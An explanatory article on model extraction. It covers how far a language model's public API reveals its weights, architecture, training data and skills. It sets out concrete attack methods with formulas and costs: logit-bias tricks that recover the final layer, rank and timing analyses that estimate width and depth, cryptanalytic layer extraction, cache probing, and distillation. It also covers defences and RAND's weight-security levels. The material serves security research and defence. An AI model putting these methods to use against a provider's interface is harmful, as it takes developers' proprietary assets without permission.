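# What a model's public interface exposes and what stays with its developer: weights, architecture, pre-training data and trained skills

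## What users see, what developers keep, and what "exposed" means

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies sell access to their strongest models without handing over the models themselves. Customers get answers from a model by typing into a chat product or by having their software send requests to a programming interface (API). Both are public interfaces. Someone who can query a model this way but cannot see its files or internal states has black-box access.

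For about two decades, researchers have studied how much someone can learn about a model through its public interface. They call the attempt model extraction or model stealing. A language model has four things that might be exposed. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and the architecture is the design those numbers fit into. The pre-training data is the very large body of text the model learned from first. The trained skills are those the developer added in later training, such as following instructions, reasoning at length and using tools. How much is exposed differs among the four, and it also depends on what "exposed" means, because a company can keep every file safe and still find that a competitor's model does the same work.

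### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The company's software usually puts some instructions of its own in front of the question, then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns the sequence of tokens into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and a final matrix turns that vector into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the computation in one line:

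f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt, g is everything in the network up to the hidden vector, and W is the final matrix. The hidden vector has h entries, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. There is one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's 2023 LLaMA models had hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000.

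Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the only possible tokens were "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. A sampling program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. The logits are divided by a setting called temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 would raise "Paris" to about 98%. The chosen token is added to the end of the text, and the computation runs again for each remaining token of the answer.

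Users get the text, and software that calls an API can get somewhat more. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, lists token counts, the reason the model stopped writing and, on request, log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities above) for at most 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The caller can also make chosen tokens more or less likely by adding a "logit bias" between −100 and 100. Twenty values are a small fraction of 100,000, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial model whose API returned all the logits. The hidden vector, the matrix W and everything inside g stay on the company's servers.

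The strongest models no longer return any log-probabilities. These models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step text, before they answer, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from any request that has reasoning switched on. Developers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the Gemini models on Google's cloud platform, but Google reversed this within about a year. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* where they had gone, a reply on Google's forum confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended, but gave no reason.

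The trace itself also stays hidden, and the caller sees at most a summary of it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no display setting for the Claude models returns the raw chain of thought.

### How training makes the product

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer collects an enormous amount of text, runs it through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, but it only continues text. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with more quiz questions.

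Post-training turns the base model into something a company can sell. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Through post-training, the model learns to answer questions, turn down some requests, work through hard problems and operate software tools. Post-training generally adjusts the weights that pre-training produced, so the finished model is a single set of numbers that mixes the contributions of both stages.

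*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement of its day, in which a company downloaded BERT, Google's public pre-trained model, then added a small task-specific layer and trained the whole model on labelled examples of one task. Only this second stage, fine-tuning, was private. An attacker could therefore start from the same base model as the victim, which matters when interpreting results from that period. The developers of today's leading commercial models keep both pre-training and fine-tuning private.

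### What the developer holds

The weights are the most portable asset, because anyone who has them and the architecture needs only suitable hardware to run the model. The architecture includes the number of layers, their width, the total number of parameters and other design choices. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) write in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that searching for the best architecture and training settings often costs more than the final training run.

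The developer also keeps two collections of data used to train the weights. The pre-training data includes the text and, just as important, the recipe for filtering and mixing it. The post-training data includes example answers, preference judgements and practice tasks, and is used alongside reward systems, the graders and scoring models that determine which attempts count as good. The developer keeps the model's hidden reasoning too. Unlike the other items, it is generated anew for each request, and the customer pays for it without seeing it.

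Developers have said openly that they keep all this private. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and safety.

How much of the inventory leaves the building depends on the interface.

| Interface | What the outsider gets | What the developer keeps |
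|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Answers, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning | All files and data, all token scores |
| Text-only API | Answers in bulk, token counts, control over some settings | The same |
| API with log-probabilities | Also the scores of a few likeliest tokens | All files and data, most token scores |
| Fine-tuning API | Use of a version trained further on the customer's own data | The weights of both versions |
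| Downloadable weights | Weights, architecture, every logit, the raw reasoning | Usually the training data and reward systems |

With a fine-tuning API, the customer supplies examples or a grader and the company does the training. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lists commands for managing these jobs and their checkpoints (saved stages of the trained model), but the customer can only query the result. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed this interface in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it and will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until the company retires their base models.

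When a model's weights can be downloaded, the people who run it can see its raw reasoning and choose whether to show it to end users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for people who run the company's downloadable models, advises against showing it. Having all of a model's weights still does not give someone the text used to train it.

### Three senses of "exposed"

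An outsider might obtain the artefact itself, such as the weight files, a passage of training text or the full reasoning trace. An outsider might instead infer a fact about it, such as the network's width or whether a certain novel was in the training data. Or the outsider might reproduce what the model does by building another that performs as well, without learning anything about how the original works inside.

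An interface can reveal a fact about something without revealing the thing itself. For example, OpenAI does not return the text of a model's hidden reasoning, but it does return the number of reasoning tokens, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, because customers pay for them. Every caller therefore learns the length of the reasoning trace without obtaining the trace. This does not settle whether someone can train a model to reason equally well.

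The line between obtaining something and inferring facts about it is not always sharp. Someone who infers every fact about an architecture has obtained the architecture. The difference is clearer for weights. Someone who learns that a model has a hidden dimension of 2,048 knows a fact about the weights, while someone who recovers the numbers in its final matrix has part of the weights themselves. Carlini and colleagues did both with two small OpenAI models.

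Researchers draw these distinctions differently. *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates functionality extraction, which aims at a substitute that behaves much like the original, from component extraction, which aims at weights or design. It says component extraction particularly threatens models on phones and similar devices, where an attacker may have physical access to the hardware. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), however, classifies the recovery of parameters and architecture as functionality extraction. A headline that someone has "extracted" a model could therefore refer to anything from the recovery of one weight matrix to a chatbot with a similar style.

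### Accuracy and fidelity

Reproduction comes in degrees. Jagielski and colleagues, who worked mainly with image classifiers, order the possible goals from strictest to loosest.

The strictest form of extraction is exact extraction, in which the copy has the same architecture and weights as the original. It has been called a strawman because, for many networks, no amount of querying can achieve it. For example, a ReLU neuron, a common type, passes on positive inputs and blocks negative ones. If its incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights are halved, the network behaves exactly as before. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change the behaviour either. Because many sets of weights produce identical behaviour, someone who sees only the behaviour cannot tell which set the developer has. Queries can at most achieve functionally equivalent extraction, in which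 the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

Below that, Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures:

- Task accuracy is the probability that copy(x) = y, where x is a problem from the task and y is its correct answer.
- Fidelity is the probability that copy(x) = original(x), where x comes from some chosen range of inputs.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the original. If the original model gets 90 out of 100 exam questions right, a copy that gives the same answer to every question, mistakes included, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. A model that gets all 100 right has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity. A thief who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while someone who plans to attack the original and wants a private copy to practise on needs the copy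 to make the same mistakes as well.

Carlini and colleagues use the same two terms but define fidelity more strictly, requiring the copy to match the original, at least approximately, on all inputs. In Jagielski's sense, a copy can have high fidelity on photographs of animals and low fidelity on everything else, so a fidelity figure means little unless one knows which inputs it covers. "Functional equivalence" is a very strong property that puts a model among the exact copies, whereas a functional copy in the ordinary sense only performs about as well as the original on some tasks.

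Krishna and colleagues showed that a copied model can perform a task nearly as well as the original without closely matching its answers on other inputs. They copied a BERT model that answers questions about a passage of text by querying it with Wikipedia passages and questions made of words picked at random from each passage, then training the copy on its answers. For an estimated $115 of queries, the copy reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) of 86.1 on real questions, 95% of the original's 90.6. On new nonsense questions of the kind used in its training, the copy's answers matched the original's with an F1 of only 59.2.

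That result is less of a failure of copying than it sounds. The same researchers trained five versions of the original on identical data, changing only the random seed, and these versions agreed with one another at 90.4 on real questions and 53.0 on the nonsense ones. Even with the developer's own data and training recipe, a copy would not have matched the original much more closely on the nonsense questions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a similar result, in which an attacker with all the training data and settings reached at most 93.4% fidelity.

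### A student that matches its teacher

Suppose a developer's model, the teacher, solves 90 out of 100 competition mathematics problems, and another company's model, the student, also solves 90. The two share no weights, architecture or training data, which makes it harder to use these definitions to say what has leaked.

The student's owner has not obtained any of the teacher's artefacts and need not have inferred any facts about them. The student has reproduced a skill at the level of task accuracy, which makes it a functional copy for competition mathematics. Its score is not evidence of fidelity to the teacher, because mathematics problems have right answers and two good models will converge on them. Two models that each solve 90 of the same 100 problems must agree on at least 80, even if they were developed independently. If the student also makes the same odd mistakes as the teacher,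 that is some evidence of copying, although models with similar training may share mistakes anyway.

Whether the teacher's interface exposed the skill depends on how the student acquired it. The student's owner may have sent the teacher thousands of problems and trained the student on the answers, which is distillation. In that case the interface exposed the skill, even though the teacher's files stayed with its developer. The two models would still share no training data, because the answers are new text that the teacher's developer never trained on. If the owner instead hired mathematicians and built its own reward system, the interface exposed nothing. The student scores 90 on the exam in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about how it was trained.

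## Weights: what queries can and cannot recover

Researchers have extracted weights from commercial language models through the public interface, but only from the last layer. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models for less than $20. The method is mostly linear algebra, and a small example shows why it worked and why it got no further than the last layer.

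### How the final matrix shows through the scores

The final matrix W, which turns the hidden vector into logits, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns, where h is the model's width. W stays the same from prompt to prompt, so the prompt affects the logits only through the hidden vector. There may be 100,000 logits, but the h numbers in that vector determine them all.

In a toy model with h = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, each token's logit is the dot product of its row of W and the hidden vector.

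| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt 1 (hidden vector 1, 2) | Logit, prompt 2 (hidden vector 3, 1) | Logit, prompt 3 (hidden vector −1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

An outsider with access to all the logits sees the last three columns of figures but not the hidden vectors or W. The third of these columns is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns. A model of width 2 can produce at most two independent columns, so the outsider concludes that h = 2.

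In general, let Q be the matrix whose columns are the logit vectors for n prompts, and H the matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors. Then

Q = W · H

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. Q is the product of W and H, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors. W has only h columns, so the rank of Q is at most h. The rank of Q equals h if W and H both have rank h, which requires at least h prompts.

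Computers round their numbers, so a redundant column is never an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the singular values of Q, which measure how far its columns spread in each independent direction. The toy matrix has singular values of about 8.0, 6.3 and 0. In a real model the values after the h-th are tiny instead of zero, and the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. On five of six models whose widths were public, the drop came within one place of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a nominal width of 768. Its drop came at 757 because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

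The same data yield most of W. In the toy case, the outsider can keep the first two columns of logits as a 4-by-2 matrix, which equals W · G, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix of the two unknown hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues get a numerically better version by factorising Q with the singular value decomposition, but their result is also W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

More queries cannot remove G entirely, because a second model with the final matrix W · G and every hidden vector multiplied by the inverse of G would return identical logits for every prompt. In the toy case, W has eight numbers and G has four, so an outsider can learn four. These are the coefficients of two rules that anyone can check against the table: C's logit is always A's plus B's, and D's is always twice A's minus B's.

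Most current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which removes some of the ambiguity because it puts the hidden vectors on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, fitted that ellipsoid for a toy model of width 64 and recovered W up to a rotation, which halves the number of unknowns. The rotation stays unknown because rotating every hidden vector and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves the logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues had shown that recovering W up to a rotation was possible in principle but had no efficient way to do it for large models.

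### Getting full scores from a limited interface

In early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also accepted a logit bias. A user could combine the two features to reconstruct the full list of logits.

Say R is the likeliest token and the attacker wants the logit of some unlikely token i. A large bias b pushes i into the top five, and the response then contains log-probabilities for both. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every one of them, so the differences survive:

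logit(i) − logit(R) = logprob(i) − logprob(R) − b

With a bias of 100 on token i, a returned value 97 above token R's means that i's true logit is 3 below R's. One of the five returned values is always R's, so each query measures four other tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the width, h, takes fewer queries because logits for slightly more than h tokens are enough.

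This still works without log-probabilities, because the attacker can raise the bias on a token until it just overtakes R in the answer. The bias needed equals the gap between the two logits. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind used 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

### What came out in 2024

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try the attack on five models available on January 1, 2024. Extracting the full final layer cost about $4 for ada and about $12 for babbage, and revealed their previously undisclosed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI helped compare the recovered matrices with the real ones, and after accounting for the unknown G, the typical error was below 0.0007. The researchers then deleted the data. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they extracted only the width, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed both widths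 and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the full layer would have cost under $2,000 for the cheaper version and $8,000 for the other.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and at the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the count up, but nobody has publicly confirmed that number.

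Finlayson and colleagues also saw a use for the result unrelated to theft. Rules like the toy model's "C is A plus B" hold for every output of one model and almost certainly fail for any other, so they work as a signature. A customer could use them to detect that a provider had changed the model without saying so, or that a company was reselling someone else's. The researchers thought these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, and that knowing the width would not help a competitor build a better model.

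OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped giving callers log-probabilities for the tokens of their own prompt, and access to those would have made the attack even cheaper. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by July 2026 most commercial providers returned at most the log-probability of the token the model chose and no longer accepted a logit bias, so neither 2024 attack would run. Ellis and colleagues can still roughly estimate the width from what is left, but they recover no weights. OpenAI's reference page still lists the settings for log-probabilities and logit bias.

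Removing the logit bias is the more important of the two restrictions, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to rebuild full outputs without it. But customers used the bias to ban words and steer the text, and Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a plain list of forbidden tokens. They also considered adding noise to the logits. Khilar's toy experiments suggest that noise protects the matrix better than it protects the width. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, while the recovered width was correct at every noise level tried.

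### A small share of the model

The final matrix of Meta's LLaMA 7B holds 32,000 × 4,096 weights (vocabulary times width), or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model. LLaMA 65B is twice as wide, so its final matrix holds 262 million weights, but these are only 0.4% of the model. The share falls because the final matrix grows in proportion to the width, whereas the matrices inside the network grow with the width squared, and larger models usually have more layers too. In a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 16,384, the final matrix would hold under 0.2% of the weights.

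The final matrix is also of little use alone. It only turns a hidden vector into scores, and the other 98% or more of the weights compute that vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the matrix.

### Why the other layers do not follow

The attack depends on the model's last step being a plain matrix multiplication. Every earlier layer includes nonlinear operations, so its effects do not combine linearly as the logits do. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer.

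An outsider can use queries to recover the weights of small networks built from ReLU neurons. Suppose a network has a single input x and a single neuron, and its output is 3 · ReLU(2x − 4). The output is zero until x reaches 2 and then climbs with a slope of 6. By trying values of x close together, an outsider can find the kink at 2 and the slope of 6, which is all that queries can reveal about the neuron. With many inputs, the changes of slope at a kink give all the neuron's incoming weights up to a common scale. The attacker then removes the first layer's effect and starts on the second. When other neurons contribute slopes of their own, a kink does not show on which side the neuron is active, and early methods needed exponential time to work this out. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) describes later methods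 that need only polynomial time, one of which extracted a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. According to a news item from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), researchers can now extract such networks in polynomial time from the final label alone, such as "dog" or "car", without seeing any scores.

Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why none of this scaled to production language models in 2024:

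- The models take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot nudge an input by a tiny amount and watch the output move.
- They use activation functions other than ReLU, without sharp kinks.
- They contain components that the attacks could not handle, attention among them.
- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far.
- Their interfaces return numbers of limited precision.

Cryptographers have since removed several of these obstacles, mostly in 2026. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extended the attacks to smooth activation functions and concluded that smoothness gives no effective protection. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, then extracted a layer of attention, the step in which a language model combines information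 from different tokens. The layer had six heads (parallel copies of the step), but its token vectors had only eight numbers each.

Language models are stacks of similar blocks, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The largest advance so far came in December 2026, when Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered one complete block with 1.05 million parameters in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. They worked out the combined effect of the attention heads, then the feed-forward step, then the individual heads, and finally adjusted everything together to fit the observed outputs. All 72 trials on blocks of various sizes succeeded, including those in 16-bit arithmetic, where the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%. The 16-bit results answer part of an objection raised a month earlier in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*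 (2026), which noted that the polynomial-time attacks on ReLU networks typically relied on 64-bit numbers.

A customer of a commercial model could not run the attack, though. Zheng and colleagues fed the block arbitrary real-valued vectors and received its full output vector for each query, whereas a customer can submit only tokens from a fixed list and gets text back. They also knew the architecture, and the weights were random rather than trained. A real model has dozens of blocks in a row, so a block's output is visible only after passing through all the later ones. Zheng and colleagues cite concurrent work on several layers at once, but it used very small artificial models, 128-bit arithmetic and access to all the final internal vectors. They list extending the attack to several coupled blocks and to trained models as future work.

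So the weights of these models are protected mainly because outsiders cannot choose the internal inputs or see the internal outputs. The mathematics of the models does not protect them. A case from July 2026 shows how exposing internal outputs can weaken this protection. Some privacy systems let a customer use a model without showing the company the input, and to save computing time they pass the model's internal activations to the customer in shuffled order. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) undid the shuffling and recovered close approximations of the weights of two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, for about $1 in queries.

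Khilar goes further and argues that the weights below the last layer cannot be fully recovered from queries, even in principle. In a toy model where prompts could move the internal vectors in only 8 of 64 directions, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one inner matrix had no effect on any output, so queries could not determine them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will recover a model's exact weights from ordinary prompts. It is a weaker argument against recovering an equivalent model, because a copy doesn't need the numbers that never affect an output. The toy model also doesn't show how many directions prompts can reach in a large trained model.

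### Counting the bits

If the interface returns only text, there is a limit that holds whatever method the attacker uses. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore carries at most about 17,000 bits. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Dividing one by the other gives

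1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 17,000 ≈ 940 million answers

An attacker needs about a billion answers to recover every bit of an arbitrary set of weights, even if every token carries as much information as possible.

Real answers reveal far less than that. Much of a text is predictable to anyone who knows the language and the subject, and a predictable token carries little information about the weights. Some of the unpredictability comes from random sampling, which carries no information about them either. If each token revealed one bit about the weights, the attacker would need 16 billion answers. A working method can also need far more data than the ideal. Zheng and colleagues' attack used 268,088 output vectors of 256 numbers each to recover 1.05 million parameters, or about 65 numbers for every parameter, under conditions far more favourable than text.

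The bound's first weakness is that a rich attacker might be able to afford a billion answers. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total a trillion tokens and cost $10 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. For comparison, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4. But the bound is only a minimum, and no known method would recover the weights from any multiple of that number of answers.

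The minimum number of answers also depends on the assumptions. Companies often store the weights of deployed models in 4 bits each, which cuts the minimum to about 240 million. If the interface also returns twenty log-probabilities per token, at 32 bits each, they add 640 bits to the 17 carried by the token itself, and the minimum for the 4-bit weights falls to roughly 6 million. Restricting log-probabilities therefore helps against future extraction methods as well as those from 2024.

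The bound applies only to copying the weights exactly. Training another model to do the same work may require a tiny fraction of the information needed to copy them.

### Storage and staff

Copying the weights is much easier for someone with access to the files than recovering them through queries. A trillion 16-bit weights take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 27 minutes. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, cases in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks involved copies of the files, not weights reconstructed from the model's answers.

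RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at the leading AI companies. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, there are 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. RAND's most urgent recommendations mostly concern where the weight files are stored and who can access them. The report advises companies to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, watch for insider threats, and encrypt the weights even while the model is running. It also recommends hardening the interfaces through which people use the model, so that nobody can extract the weight files through them.

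The size of the weight files helps the defender. Two terabytes leaving a building are easier to notice than a short document, and RAND suggests physically limiting the bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. Transferring two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 18 days at 10 megabits per second.

RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024 it considered SL5 protection infeasible for models connected to the internet and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Companies do not publish their level. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, which is meant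 to stop organised criminals and insiders, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *Securing AI from exfiltration* (2026) describes an SL5 Task Force that is trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt. It also describes security teams that want stronger protection without slowing development. If these accounts are right, the leading companies' weights are reasonably safe from customers but much less safe from a determined government.

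The same measures protect a company's other secrets less well. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's levels to techniques and design know-how, and found these harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. For example, an engineer who changes jobs can easily remember how many layers the model has.

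## Architecture: how much of the design can be inferred

Without inside information, researchers have to infer a model's design from its answers and how long they take to arrive. They have used both to estimate a model's width, depth (the number of layers) and parameter count. These methods work fairly well on open-weight models, whose designs are public. For the leading closed models, size estimates differ by a factor of three or more, and there is almost nothing to check them against.

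### Facts that leave a mark

Outsiders can infer a design choice only if it changes something they can measure. Width limits the rank of the matrix of output scores, which is how the 2024 attacks found it. Every layer adds computation, so depth affects response time. The parameter count limits how many facts and how much text the model can store.

Response times can also reveal the type of network. With prompt caching, a provider saves its intermediate results for a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. This only works in a decoder-only network, where each token draws on the tokens before it but not those after it. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for caching in text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. Gu and colleagues sent it prompts of 5,000 random letters, then new prompts that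 shared the first 95% with the old ones. The API responded faster to the new prompts than to unrelated ones, which is evidence that the model is decoder-only, something OpenAI had not disclosed.

Gu and colleagues warned the providers, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between customers. Separating the caches protects each customer's prompts from other customers but doesn't hide the architecture, because a customer can run the same test on their own cache.

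Most other choices leave little or no known trace. The training code and the order of the training data affect the answers only through the finished weights, and many different training runs could produce models that answer about equally well. Details inside the layers, such as the number of attention heads, affect speed and size, but so do many other things. None of the three methods below recovers these details.

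### Width and depth from single scores and response times

NightVision, a method Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, requires the log-probability of one token per answer, control over the temperature, and a way to time responses. Without the logit bias that the 2024 attacks used, a caller sees only the log-probability of the token the model picked, and has to collect log-probabilities for the same tokens under thousands of different prompts before the rank argument applies.

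Ellis and colleagues therefore looked for prompts that almost any token might follow. Strings of five random characters from emoji, Braille, Arabic and other scripts work well, and a temperature of 2 spreads the probabilities further. They drew up to a million one-token answers to each of 20,000 such prompts, kept only the tokens that appeared for every retained prompt, and arranged the log-probabilities in a matrix. The matrix's spectrum declines gradually, without the sharp drop seen in the 2024 attacks, so the program finds the point where the curve bends most and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128.

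On 32 open-weight models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The worst errors were between 49% and 64%, probably because even this many samples were too few. With too few samples, the method tends to underestimate the width.

For depth, the attacker sends very long prompts and asks for a single token back, so that nearly all the delay comes from reading the prompt. Attention compares each token with the others, which means that doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the work. Ellis and colleagues model the time as

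T ≈ β · L · h · ℓ² + α

where L is the number of layers, h the width and ℓ the length of the prompt. They fit β and α on models whose designs are known, then measure how the target's response time grows with ℓ² and solve for L. If the time grows twice as fast as it does for a 32-layer model of the same width on the same hardware, the target has about 64 layers.

The parameter count then follows from the usual proportions of a LLaMA-style model. With V for the size of the vocabulary and Ellis and colleagues' default proportions, it comes to roughly

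P ≈ 2 · V · h + 13 · L · h²

For Llama 3.1 8B (V = 128,256, h = 4,096, L = 32), this gives the correct count of 8.03 billion parameters. The match is expected because the default proportions come from Llama 3 8B.

When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width, the average error on depth and parameter count was about 53% for models above three billion parameters. When they used the estimated width instead, as an attacker would have to, the errors on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters averaged about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

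The main assumption, that one value of β fits every model, fails for the Qwen 3.5 family, in which some layers do work proportional to ℓ instead of ℓ². Hardware also affects the timing. *InputSnatch* (2024), a study of timing attacks on users' prompts, found that the time to the first token varied with model size, the chips, the way the provider splits the model across them and the sampling settings. Ellis and colleagues transferred their calibration from one type of Nvidia chip to another with an average error of about 50%, but they needed some reference models running on the target's hardware. An outsider may have no such models on a commercial provider's servers, and the experiments did not include a commercial interface.

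The timing stage takes about 10 million tokens. The width stage takes far more. For models with billions of parameters, Ellis and colleagues needed more than 2 × 10¹¹ tokens in total, nearly all of them input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, which would put the bill at $2 million, but Astra, which always reasons, returns no log-probabilities. GPT-6 Sol is a more plausible target because OpenAI lets developers switch off its reasoning. The same number of tokens would cost $400,000 at OpenAI's price of $2 per million input tokens for Sol, and $20,000 at the $0.10 that Yotta Labs (2026) reports for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the family.

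These are low-end estimates. The median budget in the experiments was twice as large, and no model tested was wider than 4,096. At about 40 tokens per call, using 2 × 10¹¹ tokens would take five billion calls, which a provider would be very likely to notice.

### Models with two sizes

NightVision's formula for the parameter count assumes a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, but many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this design using Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight parallel versions of each feed-forward step, called experts. A small routing network picks two of the eight for each token. All 47 billion of the model's parameters take up memory, but only 13 billion are used in the computation for any one token.

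Measuring computation and measuring storage can therefore give very different sizes for the same model without either being wrong. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active. The formula above, applied to its true width (2,048), depth (48) and vocabulary (151,936), gives 3.2 billion, close to the active count and about a tenth of the total.

A model's performance may not match what either its total or its active parameter count would suggest. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested how well simple classifiers could use a model's internal states to tell true statements from false ones. A Qwen model with 34.7 billion total and 3 billion active parameters performed like a dense model between those sizes, nearer the total on a logarithmic scale. A mixture-of-experts model from Google's Gemma family showed the same pattern.

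### Size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how much factual knowledge it stores. A model can compute a sum it has never seen, but it has to store the year in which a minor museum opened, which it cannot derive. Earlier experiments found that models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year that could be any of about 500 takes about nine bits, so a model that stores a great many such facts must be large.

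Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. A model with half a billion parameters can answer the easiest. Many of the hardest ask for the research field of a little-cited computer scientist, and for a paper, system, institution or co-author to show that the model isn't guessing. The method needs only the model's text output, so it also works on models that always reason before answering and whose log-probabilities are unavailable.

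Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, by fitting a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the parameter count. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910), and each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the parameter count that corresponds to its score on this line.

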